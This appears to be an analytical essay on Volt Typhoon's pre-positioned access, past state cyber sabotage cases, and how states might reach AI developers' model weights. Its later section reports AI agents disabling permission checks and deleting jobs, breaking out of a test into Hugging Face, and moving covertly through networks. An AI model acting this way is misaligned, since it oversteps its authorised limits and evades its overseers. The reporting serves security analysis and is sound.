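In August 2024 David Frederick, the NSA's assistant deputy director for China, was asked how the United States planned to deter Volt Typhoon. "I don't have a good answer to that," he replied, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA's China specialist*. He thought the hackers would have no motive to stop, because the access gives China an advantage in a conflict and there are so many networks to choose from. Liesyl Franz, a State Department official, said her department was publicly naming the states behind such attacks more often, but acknowledged that this was not slowing the group much.

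Lonergan and Poznansky (2025), in *A Tale of Two Typhoons*, argue that deterrence is more likely to work against China using its access for disruption than against espionage. A spy benefits as soon as information arrives, so a threat made afterwards comes too late. China has not yet carried out the disruption that worries Washington most, so the United States still has time to influence its decision. They conclude that the United States should concentrate on preventing a war, because China is unlikely to attack infrastructure deliberately outside a crisis or war.

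If war came anyway, they would expect threats to do little to protect military targets. A Chinese government already fighting American forces would use whatever it had to slow them down, so it would be better to prepare ports and bases to keep working under attack. But China might spare civilian targets, either for fear of uniting the American public behind the war or because the United States had threatened comparable damage in return. To make that threat credible, the United States would have to reveal something about its own capabilities beforehand, so it would face the same conflict between secrecy and deterrence as China.

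Other analysts want Washington to deliver stronger warnings. *The Element of Surprise*, published by the US Institute of Peace, calls for making clear to Xi that China would suffer comparable or worse damage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the president to deliver the message personally. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) called on Donald Trump to raise the intrusions when he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations article on Trump's cyber strategy says that China's cyber operations serve what its leaders regard as core national interests, which is a reason to doubt that warnings would be enough.

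So far, American pressure has not stopped China from seeking access. Volt Typhoon continued to break into US networks after the public accusations, the removal of its router network and the warning in Geneva. In September 2026, *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Segal and Ferren, 2026) still called for a strategy to counter China's leverage.

It is harder to say whether threats have affected China's willingness to use the access. China has not disrupted American infrastructure, but it also has not fought the war it is supposedly preparing for, so its restraint may have nothing to do with American threats.

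Some evidence suggests that fear of the consequences can influence Chinese leaders. According to Cunningham, they realised around 2010 how vulnerable China's own networks were and began to worry that their army's cyber operations might backfire. They responded by tightening control over who could order an attack, while the army kept preparing for one.

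## When states have used access they had held

Volt Typhoon has caused no known disruption, so evidence of how states use access they have held comes from other cases. Hackers linked to Russia have used such access against energy companies in Ukraine and Poland. The United States and Israel have used it in military operations, and the United States also prepared an attack on Iran's infrastructure that it never carried out. Investigators examined the damaged computers in Ukraine and Poland, but public information about the Venezuela and Iran cases consists of a few sentences from officials, reports from anonymous sources and a good deal of speculation.

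### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 250,000 people in Ukraine, a figure given in ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The hackers belonged to Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. They had entered the networks of regional electricity companies at least six months earlier, through infected email attachments, and used the time to steal passwords and learn the control systems. On the day of the attack, they logged in remotely and opened circuit breakers. They also disabled backup power supplies and the converters that carry commands to substations, so the companies could not restore power from their control rooms. Engineers drove out and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

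Sandworm struck again on 17 December 2016, at a single transmission substation near Kyiv, and cut part of the capital's supply for about an hour. This time malware sent the commands. The hackers also tried to disable a protective relay. Dragos later concluded that they wanted the equipment to be damaged when engineers restored power without this protection. This failed, and they achieved much less than they had prepared for.

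Nobody has established why Sandworm chose either date.

### The invasion of 2022

Hackers appear to have timed their attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, they disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to one of the company's satellites. They had entered through a badly configured VPN device, reached the network that manages the modems and ordered the modems to overwrite their own memory. Viasat had to ship about 30,000 replacements. It is not publicly clear how long the hackers had held their access.

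Ukraine's army used the service. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, at first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war, but he later told Zetter that the satellite link had been a backup and that the army's main connections had kept working. The attack was well timed and did lasting damage to the modems, but it may have had little effect on the fighting.

Sandworm's next known attempt on the grid failed. Its hackers had broken into a Ukrainian energy company's network by February 2022 and set a simplified version of their 2016 malware to switch off substations on the evening of 8 April. Ukrainian responders found it in time. An energy official said about two million people would otherwise have lost power.

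Sandworm succeeded that autumn, according to an investigation by the security company Mandiant (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*). The hackers were in the victim's network by June and reached the OT through a server that ran the substations' control system as a virtual machine. They inserted a virtual CD, which the control system was set to run automatically, and used the manufacturer's own software to send commands, probably to open circuit breakers. The power went out on 10 October. Volt Typhoon had reached a server of the same general type at the water utility in CISA's advisory, and the Ukrainian case shows how an attacker can use one.

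One of the attack files was dated 23 September, so the hackers may have had their tool ready more than two weeks before they used it. The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Dark Reading's *Sandworm Cyberattackers Down Ukrainian Power Grid During Missile Strikes* puts the barrage at 84 cruise missiles. Proska and colleagues thought the hackers might have been waiting for a particular moment, but lacked the evidence to link the cyberattack to the missile strikes. They did not publish the size or length of the outage.

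Two days later the hackers wiped files on the company's office computers but left the control system alone, although wiping it would have helped hide what they had done. The investigators saw this as a possible sign that different teams had failed to coordinate. If so, even an experienced group fighting a war in a neighboring country had trouble timing its operations.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident-response team, describes the attacks in detail.

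The large heat plant is the closest known parallel to the Volt Typhoon intrusions. Between March and July, intruders explored its network, mostly during business hours. They opened files on machines whose names included "scada", the usual abbreviation for industrial control systems, and in late July they copied the database of every account. Investigators found no further activity until late in the year, when someone stole the passwords again. On 29 December the hackers sent out a wiper, a program that destroys files, and it began running on more than 100 machines. Security software stopped it when it started altering decoy files. The hackers tried a modified version the same day and failed again, although they overwrote parts of some server disks.

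CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible for both periods of activity, but thought the lack of activity after July suggested a single, patient intruder. An investigator who examined the Polish plant in August, before the sabotage, would have seen stolen passwords, an interest in control systems and no further activity. American agencies came to suspect Volt Typhoon of preparing for sabotage largely because of the same kind of evidence.

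At the wind and solar farms, the hackers entered through firewalls that required only a password. They then used factory-set passwords to load corrupted software onto controllers or delete their files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska's analysis, the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

Hackers also attacked a smaller heat plant, serving 50,000 residents, that morning. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes what they found. The hackers went through a wind farm's firewall to a cellular router connected to a private mobile network, which the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other. The hackers began scanning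 it on 18 December and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory-set password. On 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, and locked the controllers with new passwords.

The operators reset the controllers and reloaded backups while the hackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector.

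The evidence points to Russia, but investigators disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely matched those of Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different Russian group. Nobody has explained publicly why the hackers chose 29 December.

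### Nitro Zeus

The best-known example of access that a state prepared but did not use is Nitro Zeus, an American plan to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict* (Mazetti and Sanger, 2016) traces the plan to the Bush administration and reports that it grew in 2009 and 2010, when White House officials feared that Israel would attack Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into a war. The work involved thousands of military and intelligence personnel, cost tens of millions of dollars and included placing implants in Iranian networks. The account relies on interviews with participants, and the White House and the Pentagon declined to comment.

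The implants could be used to monitor Iran as well as attack it, on the president's order. The attack was planned for a war that did not happen, and the government shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement took effect. Planners were unsure how well it would work, because they knew little about how Iran's networks were connected and found the effects on civilians hard to predict. They also noted that shutting down a power grid is easier than restarting it.

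Lin (2016), in *What Do We Do In the Aftermath of a Planned Cyberattack*, guessed that the United States had most likely left the Nitro Zeus implants in place. If so, a state can abandon a plan but keep the access it gained for it. The United States used cyber operations against Iran in support of bombing in 2025 and again in 2026, but no public evidence connects those operations with Nitro Zeus.

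### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that as the helicopters neared the coast, US Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies began "layering different effects" to clear a path for them (Breaking Defense, 2026). President Trump said the lights of Caracas had gone off "due to a certain expertise that we have". In these statements, which are the main official ones, neither man said that a cyberattack caused the blackout.

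Anonymous officials told the *New York Times* that cyber weapons had knocked out power, radar and handheld radios, according to DefenseScoop. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* adds that the hackers restored most of the city's electricity within minutes, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was seized had no power for up to three days.

Photographs and videos from Caracas show bullet holes, burned equipment and oil leaks at three or more substations. Experts interviewed for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* thought this damage was enough to explain the outages. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, said her team had seen no widespread blackout. Power returned within minutes in a few places, as one would expect after a cyberattack, and after a couple of hours elsewhere. Any estimate of how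 long the United States had held access is a guess. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, thought finding the cyber targets had probably taken months. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* concluded that the raid succeeded but that the contribution of cyber operations was fundamentally unclear.

Officials said more about Iran. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Two days later, Caine said that Cyber Command had been among the "first movers", according to Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Caine said space and cyber operations had disrupted communications and sensors and left Iran unable to "see, coordinate or respond effectively", but he gave no technical details.

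The most detailed account of the attack on Khamenei comes from anonymous sources in the *Financial Times*, which *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) summarises. Israel had spent years gaining access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and to the mobile phone networks. It used this access to learn the habits of officials' bodyguards and drivers, then to confirm that Khamenei was meeting senior officials on the morning of the attack. It also interfered with about a dozen phone towers near his compound so that phones seemed busy when called and his guards could not receive a warning, according to a version of the story in *The News International*.

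Israel had been spying through the cameras and phone networks all along, then also used the phone network for disruption at a time it chose. If the reporting is accurate, this is a documented case of espionage turning into sabotage, which a defender cannot rule out after finding a spy.

Iran may also have prepared access in advance. Axios (2026) reported that Iranian hackers are known for laying the groundwork for attacks months or years before tensions rise. Help Net Security's *Iran-linked APT targets US critical sectors with new backdoors* describes an Iranian group that was active in the networks of an American bank and an airport from early February, about three weeks before the war. The group is known for espionage, so its presence does not establish that it planned any disruption. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*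 (2026) reports that Iranian-affiliated hackers also attacked industrial controllers in American infrastructure during 2026. Those controllers were exposed to the internet, so an attacker could find and enter them when needed, without holding access beforehand.

### The cases compared

| Case | From entry to use | Timing or trigger | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | At least 6 months | Unknown | About 250,000 people lost power | Up to about 6 hours |
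| Ukraine, December 2016 | Uncertain, probably months | Unknown | Part of Kyiv lost power | About 1 hour |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Not public | Start of the invasion | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | Required replacement modems |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least 5 weeks | Set for a Friday evening during the war | None, defenders stopped it | None needed |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | At least 3 months | Coincided with missile strikes, link unproven | Power outage of unknown size | Not public |
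| Nitro Zeus, Iran | Held for years, never used (reported) | War with Iran | None | None needed |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least 3 weeks at some sites | Same day as the heat plants, reason unknown | Operators lost contact, generation continued | Not public |
| Large Polish heat plant, December 2025 | About 9 months, if one group was responsible | As above | Wiper blocked, some server disks damaged | Not public |
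| Small Polish heat plant, December 2025 | 11 days | As above | Turbine stopped, no customers affected | Short, length not public |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Months (guesswork) | US raid | "Effects" (official); power, radar and radios cut (reported) | Minutes to 3 days (reported, disputed) |
| Iran, February 2026 | Years (reported) | Khamenei's meeting | Communications and sensors disrupted (official); phone towers near the compound disrupted (reported) | Not public |

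In nearly every case the attackers seem to have chosen the day of the attack, but they spent most of the time between entry and use stealing passwords, studying equipment and writing tools, rather than holding finished access. The evidence that any of them waited once access was ready is thinner, and consists of the two weeks or so before the October 2022 outage, the quiet months at the large Polish heat plant, and Nitro Zeus. The Israelis also waited, but they were collecting intelligence the whole time.

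A longer stay did not reliably produce a larger effect. The intruders at the large heat plant had perhaps nine months and achieved little, while those at the small one stopped a turbine after 11 days. The quality of the defence mattered most in Poland, since the large plant had software that caught the wiper and the small one had a controller with a factory-set password.

The seven attacks on Ukrainian and Polish energy sites had modest results. Three cut off customers' power, which returned within hours in the two cases where the length of the outage is known. Two disabled equipment without affecting customers, and defenders prevented most or all of the damage in the other two.

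### The case against cyber disruption

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer offered an explanation for this record in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Hackers have to work through systems that somebody else designed and controls, and they have to stay hidden while they do so. Maschmeyer argued that this forces them to trade off three things:

- **Speed:** how quickly they can produce an effect. Finding flaws and learning an unfamiliar system takes time.
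- **Intensity:** how much harm they can do. Greater harm usually requires access to more sensitive and better-protected machines, which takes longer and raises the risk of discovery.
- **Control:** how far the effect matches the plan. Hackers who hurry, or who aim for very large effects, are more likely to miss something or to cause damage they did not want.

Improving a cyber operation's speed, strength or predictability usually makes the other two worse. An operation that is slow, weak or unpredictable is of limited use to a commander, and Maschmeyer found that Russia's operations against Ukraine had mostly disappointed for these reasons. In 2016 Sandworm tried to cause physical damage but made mistakes. In 2017 it released NotPetya, malware that did enormous damage but spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

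The Polish attacks came four years after Maschmeyer's article and fit its argument well. At the small heat plant, where the hackers had only 11 days, they tried to reach several motor drives through the wrong port, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete. At the wind and solar farms they relied partly on automation, and when the automation failed on one device, it did not continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network.

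States that pre-position are trying to escape the trade-off by doing the slow work in peacetime. But their intruders then have to stay hidden for years instead of months, and they cannot rehearse on the real system without revealing themselves.

Sceptics can add that a country at war has simpler ways to cut the power. Patrick Miller, who testified to Congress about Littleton, asked CyberScoop why forces that were going to shoot up substations would "need cyber again". Russia had launched cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid for years before 2022. Once the invasion began, it had strong reason to do as much damage as it could, but it still depended mainly on missiles and drones. Proska and colleagues also found that Sandworm's attacks on control systems had become narrower since 2015, perhaps because wartime left less time to prepare each one.

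Even successful operations may lose their value quickly. Iran shut down its internet about four hours into the bombing. Uren doubted that this was only a response to hacking, since the government often cuts access to suppress dissent. But Uren thought that the more effective a cyber campaign is, the more likely the victim is to take drastic measures that end it. The bombing also disrupted the daily routines that had made the cameras useful.

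### When a few hours are enough

The main reply is that an attacker may need a disruption to last only a few hours, or less. Khamenei's guards needed a working phone during the few minutes when a warning could have helped. The radar and lights had to be off only until the helicopters approaching Caracas had landed. It did not matter in either case whether the victim could repair the system by the next day. An attacker may even prefer a disruption it can reverse, particularly if it wants the power back on once its troops have left.

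On this view, the Ukrainian blackouts were disappointing partly because nobody was in a position to exploit them. A six-hour outage in December 2015 had no obvious military purpose. An outage of the same length at a port where troops were loading ships might delay their departure. Cyber and physical attacks can also reinforce each other. Earl Shockley, a former power-grid engineer, suggested to CyberScoop that the Americans might have switched off the Venezuelan grid first and then physically damaged it to slow the repairs.

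RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reported Caine's claim that the effects of cyber operations in Iran lasted beyond the opening strike, with a "continuous layering" over the first 57 hours. RUSI still considered it an open question whether cyber operations mainly help with a first strike or can sustain their effects.

This reply is persuasive about timing but less so about how much the hacking contributed. In Venezuela and Iran a far stronger military attacked a weaker one, with more than 150 aircraft in the Venezuelan raid alone, and might have succeeded without any cyber operation. Officials who praise their own hackers don't have to show what would have happened without them. Even the Viasat hack, which was almost perfectly timed, left the Ukrainian army able to communicate, by Zhora's later account.

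China could follow a Volt Typhoon cyberattack on Guam with missiles, as Russia may have done after a cyberattack in October 2022. Bombing power stations in California would be far harder and more dangerous, so a cyberattack there would probably have to be carried out without military strikes. The closest precedents for the American mainland are therefore the attacks on Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 and on Poland in 2025, in which engineers limited the harm or repaired it within hours. That fits the US intelligence agencies' 2026 forecast of "significant but recoverable" disruption to transport. However, none of these attacks involved hundreds of utilities at once, and repair crews who can drive to a few dozen substations might not manage several hundred.

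### Access that nobody hears about

All but one of the cases in the table ended in an attack or an attempted one. That proportion is almost no guide to how often states use the access they hold, because an attack leaves damage for investigators to find, while unused access usually expires or stays secret. Nitro Zeus became public only because participants talked to the makers of a documentary film. For example, states might hold access to 500 networks and use it in ten. If the public learned of all ten attacks but only one unused foothold, ten of the 11 known cases would be attacks, although the true rate of use was 2%.

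Some attacks are missing from the record as well. The operators of the small Polish heat plant had contractors on site that morning and assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the failure only for information, and CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. If the hackers had attacked only that plant, the stopped turbine might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake. The October 2022 outage became public more than a year later, and the victim is still unnamed.

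The table leaves out any attacks that were mistaken for accidents, which could make cyber disruption look weaker than it is. It also leaves out any attempts that failed because the hackers had lost their access, for example because a password no longer worked, and this could make disruption look stronger than it is. A government would have little reason to disclose such a failed attempt, and the victim might never know about it.

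## What is known about state access to AI developers

Volt Typhoon's known victims are mostly utilities, telecom carriers, transport companies and defence contractors. Their cases can suggest how a state might get into an AI developer's network, but they can't show that any state has done so. There is much less direct evidence about AI developers. It consists of a handful of incidents that companies admitted or journalists uncovered, outside ratings of two companies' security, and American accusations that Chinese companies copied models without breaking into any network.

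### The weights and who can reach them

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's billions of weights. The developer stores the finished weights as files, and anyone who copies those files gets the result of the training without paying for the data, chips or researchers. They would still need chips and compatible software to run the model. But they could remove the developer's safety restrictions by retraining it, and the developer could not switch the copy off.

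A developer's other secrets are more scattered than its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that improve models. These leave traces in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A spy can therefore steal methods piece by piece and benefit from each piece, unlike weights, which are close to useless if only half are stolen.

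Weights are also large, which helps defenders. If an intruder can send out ten megabits a second without setting off an alarm, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, while copying a written description of a new training method would take less than a second.

The people who need some access to a model's weights include the researchers who train and test it, the engineers who run it for customers, and the administrators who manage accounts and machines. If the developer rents its computers, some of the cloud company's staff can also reach the machines. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, but predicted that developers would confine them to data centres.

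AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, now have access to sensitive systems too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, describes an incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. An intruder who took over such an employee's account might have been able to work through the same unmonitored agents.

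### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which has become the usual standard for judging developers' security. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. They also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each would probably stop.

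| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 is how much a state cares about one target. Volt Typhoon spread its effort over hundreds of organisations, so most of its victims probably faced something closer to a routine operation. A government that considered one American model a national priority could assign far more people to a single company, recruit its employees and tamper with its equipment, as well as hack it.

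### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security practices, said that they were not fully at level 3, and that level 3 was itself "well below what you need" against a state like China.

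The ratings are open to doubt. The two people were anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. An outsider can see which login pages a company exposes to the internet, but would struggle to learn whether a single administrator could copy its model weights.

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were meant to guard against criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days, and said that no developer of the most advanced models could stop them. A company has little reason to exaggerate this weakness, so the admission is better evidence than the leaked ratings.

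Anthropic's safety policy originally counted state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques among the attackers its protections should stop. Volt Typhoon would only partly fit this category. It uses published flaws and stolen passwords, which good ordinary security can stop, but it also uses zero-days.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. Some of them would hamper Volt Typhoon's usual methods:

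- Staff sign in with hardware keys, so a copied password is not enough.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to prove their identity again every hour, which shortens the life of a stolen session.
- Two people have to approve access to the weights.
- A cap on outgoing bandwidth slows down any copying.

Another control, which lets only approved programs run, would do less against intruders who live off the land, because they use programs the company has already approved. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell how many exceptions there are.

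Outsiders can learn less from OpenAI's public statements. In 2023 the company told VentureBeat that it offered other companies its most capable models only through an API, an interface that returns a model's answers over the internet, so that the weights stayed under control. This keeps customers away from the weights, but it would not stop an intruder already inside OpenAI's network.

Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can reach (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow a company's research while its competitors continue theirs. Anne Neuberger, the former White House cyber official, said that the developers could do much more and that the government should require them to.

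The model most worth stealing may also be one the public cannot use. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then the strongest model it offered to selected customers. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, that the company protected this model to the same standard as before and still treated state attackers as out of scope.

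### Known intrusions and insider cases

The main publicly known incidents are these:

- **April 2023.** A hacker gets into OpenAI's internal discussion forum. Company sources said that the hacker obtained nothing else, according to The Blaze, and executives decided not to make the breach public because it exposed no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual. The press revealed the breach the next year.
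- **March 2024.** US prosecutors charge a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, a case that Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalled. The files concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and the engineer had been working with companies in China.
- **October 2024.** OpenAI reports that a suspected China-based group sent its employees phishing emails carrying malware, and that its security systems blocked them.
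- **April 2026.** Anthropic learns that contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights.
- **May 2026.** Attackers plant malicious code in TanStack, a set of free programming tools, and it infects two OpenAI employees' computers. The malware reached login credentials stored there and gave the attackers a limited view of OpenAI's internal material, according to a blog post, technonovaplus' *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Cyberattack* (2026).
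- **July 2026.** OpenAI's own AI agents break out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. No state had a known part in it.
- **September 2026.** Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, break into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026)). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, as Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, noted.

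The public evidence on these cases does not show any state keeping access to an AI developer for later use, and none of the accounts describes the theft of an advanced model's weights. The two cases connected to China are an employee who took documents and a phishing attempt that failed. The list is probably incomplete. Hacktron's success is still worrying, because its team had three people and a state could assign far more.

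In *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, Woollacott quoted an expert who warned that sophisticated hackers might plant hidden back doors in AI companies and use them to shut down operations suddenly, as in the campaigns against Western infrastructure. This was a prediction and did not refer to a known foothold.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *China-Linked Threat Groups Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically generated briefing, cites the security company CrowdStrike as finding that five China-linked groups were targeting AI training data and infrastructure. The briefing identifies no victims and uses its main figure, 58%, inconsistently. TheAI infrastructure attacks by Chinese groups make up 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies according to the title, but the text gives 58% as Chinese groups' share of all such attacks, whatever the target. The briefing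 mentions Volt Typhoon only in its advice on recovering from a break-in, which is poor evidence that the group has entered an AI company.

### Copying a model without breaking in

The evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities of American models is much stronger. One way to get them is distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distills their models in breach of their terms of use.

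On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The companies targeted versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. CyberScoop reported that they spread their requests over different accounts and platforms.

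The evidence of state involvement is weaker. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, but this doesn't show that the government directed it. The agencies also inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. But six competing companies would have good commercial reasons to use distillation without any such policy. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) pointed out that it lets them acquire skills such as reasoning and coding without the full cost of development.

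A state that can get much of a model's ability through distillation has less reason to steal the weights. Distillation needs no break-in, and the usual penalty is a blocked account. The White House promised in April 2026 to counter the practice, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese developers.

But distillation is a poor substitute, because the copy only approximates the original and outsiders cannot query a model that its developer has not released. A state that wanted an unreleased model would have to steal the weights or find some other way into the developer's systems.

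Developers are also making distillation harder. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. For Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the main model writes between steps of a task. When Anthropic tested these defences by training models on the altered transcripts, the transcripts were clearly less useful for teaching coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

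If such defences improve, attackers may have more reason to steal weights. Anthropic wrote in the same risk report that theft becomes more attractive as developers close off easier routes. The distillation campaigns are therefore good evidence of demand, but they do not show how much risk anyone would take to steal the weights.

### Routes through suppliers

Several of the known incidents began at a supplier. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, and the malware on OpenAI's computers arrived in third-party software. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they exploited a flaw in Artifactory, an outside company's program for storing files (Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026)). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents in which Claude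 models got into real computer systems to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

No state is known to have had a part in any of these, but they show that a developer's security depends on more than its own defences. Volt Typhoon's intrusions into other kinds of organisation suggest, by analogy, further routes a state could use.

Identity and remote-management software would probably be the most useful to someone trying to steal model weights. A company's identity system checks each login and decides what the person may do. An intruder who controlled it might be able to sign in as two employees and so satisfy a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Volt Typhoon has exploited flaws in several remote-management products. The danger to an AI developer depends on whether such a product can reach the machines that hold the developer's weights, which companies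 seldom disclose.

Data centres hold the model weights. A model has to be loaded into the memory of working chips to answer questions, so encrypting the stored files does not fully protect it from someone who controls the machine. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies. Data centres also have operational technology (OT), which runs the cooling and power supply. An intruder who reached only this equipment could shut the machines down but would not gain access to the files on them.

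Telecommunications carriers transport a developer's traffic, most of it encrypted. A spy inside a carrier could see who connects to the developer and when, and might intercept login codes sent by text message, unless the developer uses hardware keys instead. Volt Typhoon set a more serious precedent when it used a web shell to capture login details and move from telecommunications companies into their customers' networks.

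Power companies are among Volt Typhoon's best-documented targets. Access to a utility is of little use for stealing a model, but cutting off a data centre's electricity could interrupt training or take a service offline. If China has access to utilities that supply American data centres, it could perhaps use that access to delay AI development during a crisis. US agencies already fear this kind of sabotage, though AI developers would be a new target.

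### What the lack of a known case is worth

The public learns that a state has access to a developer only if someone discovers the intrusion and someone discloses it. OpenAI discovered the 2023 breach but did not announce it. A company that found a state's hackers might also keep quiet because investigators asked it to while they watched them, as Littleton's utility did for about a month.

Recent incidents also give reason to doubt that developers would notice such access quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned about the contractors' API key from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. The earliest incident in which Claude models entered real systems happened in April 2026, and Anthropic missed it for about three months. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat, noted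 that the company began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier.

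The intruders in the Claude and OpenAI cases were models that the companies were testing and had reason to watch. A human intruder who signed in with an employee's account and deleted logs would probably be harder to find. But AI developers have far more money and expertise than a small-town utility. The FBI, Microsoft and Lumen, which discovered many of Volt Typhoon's intrusions from outside, could also warn a developer.

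The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against state access if such access would probably have been discovered. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has access to a particular developer. If such access had only a 10% chance of becoming public by now, the absence of any report should lower the estimate to about 28%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 8%.

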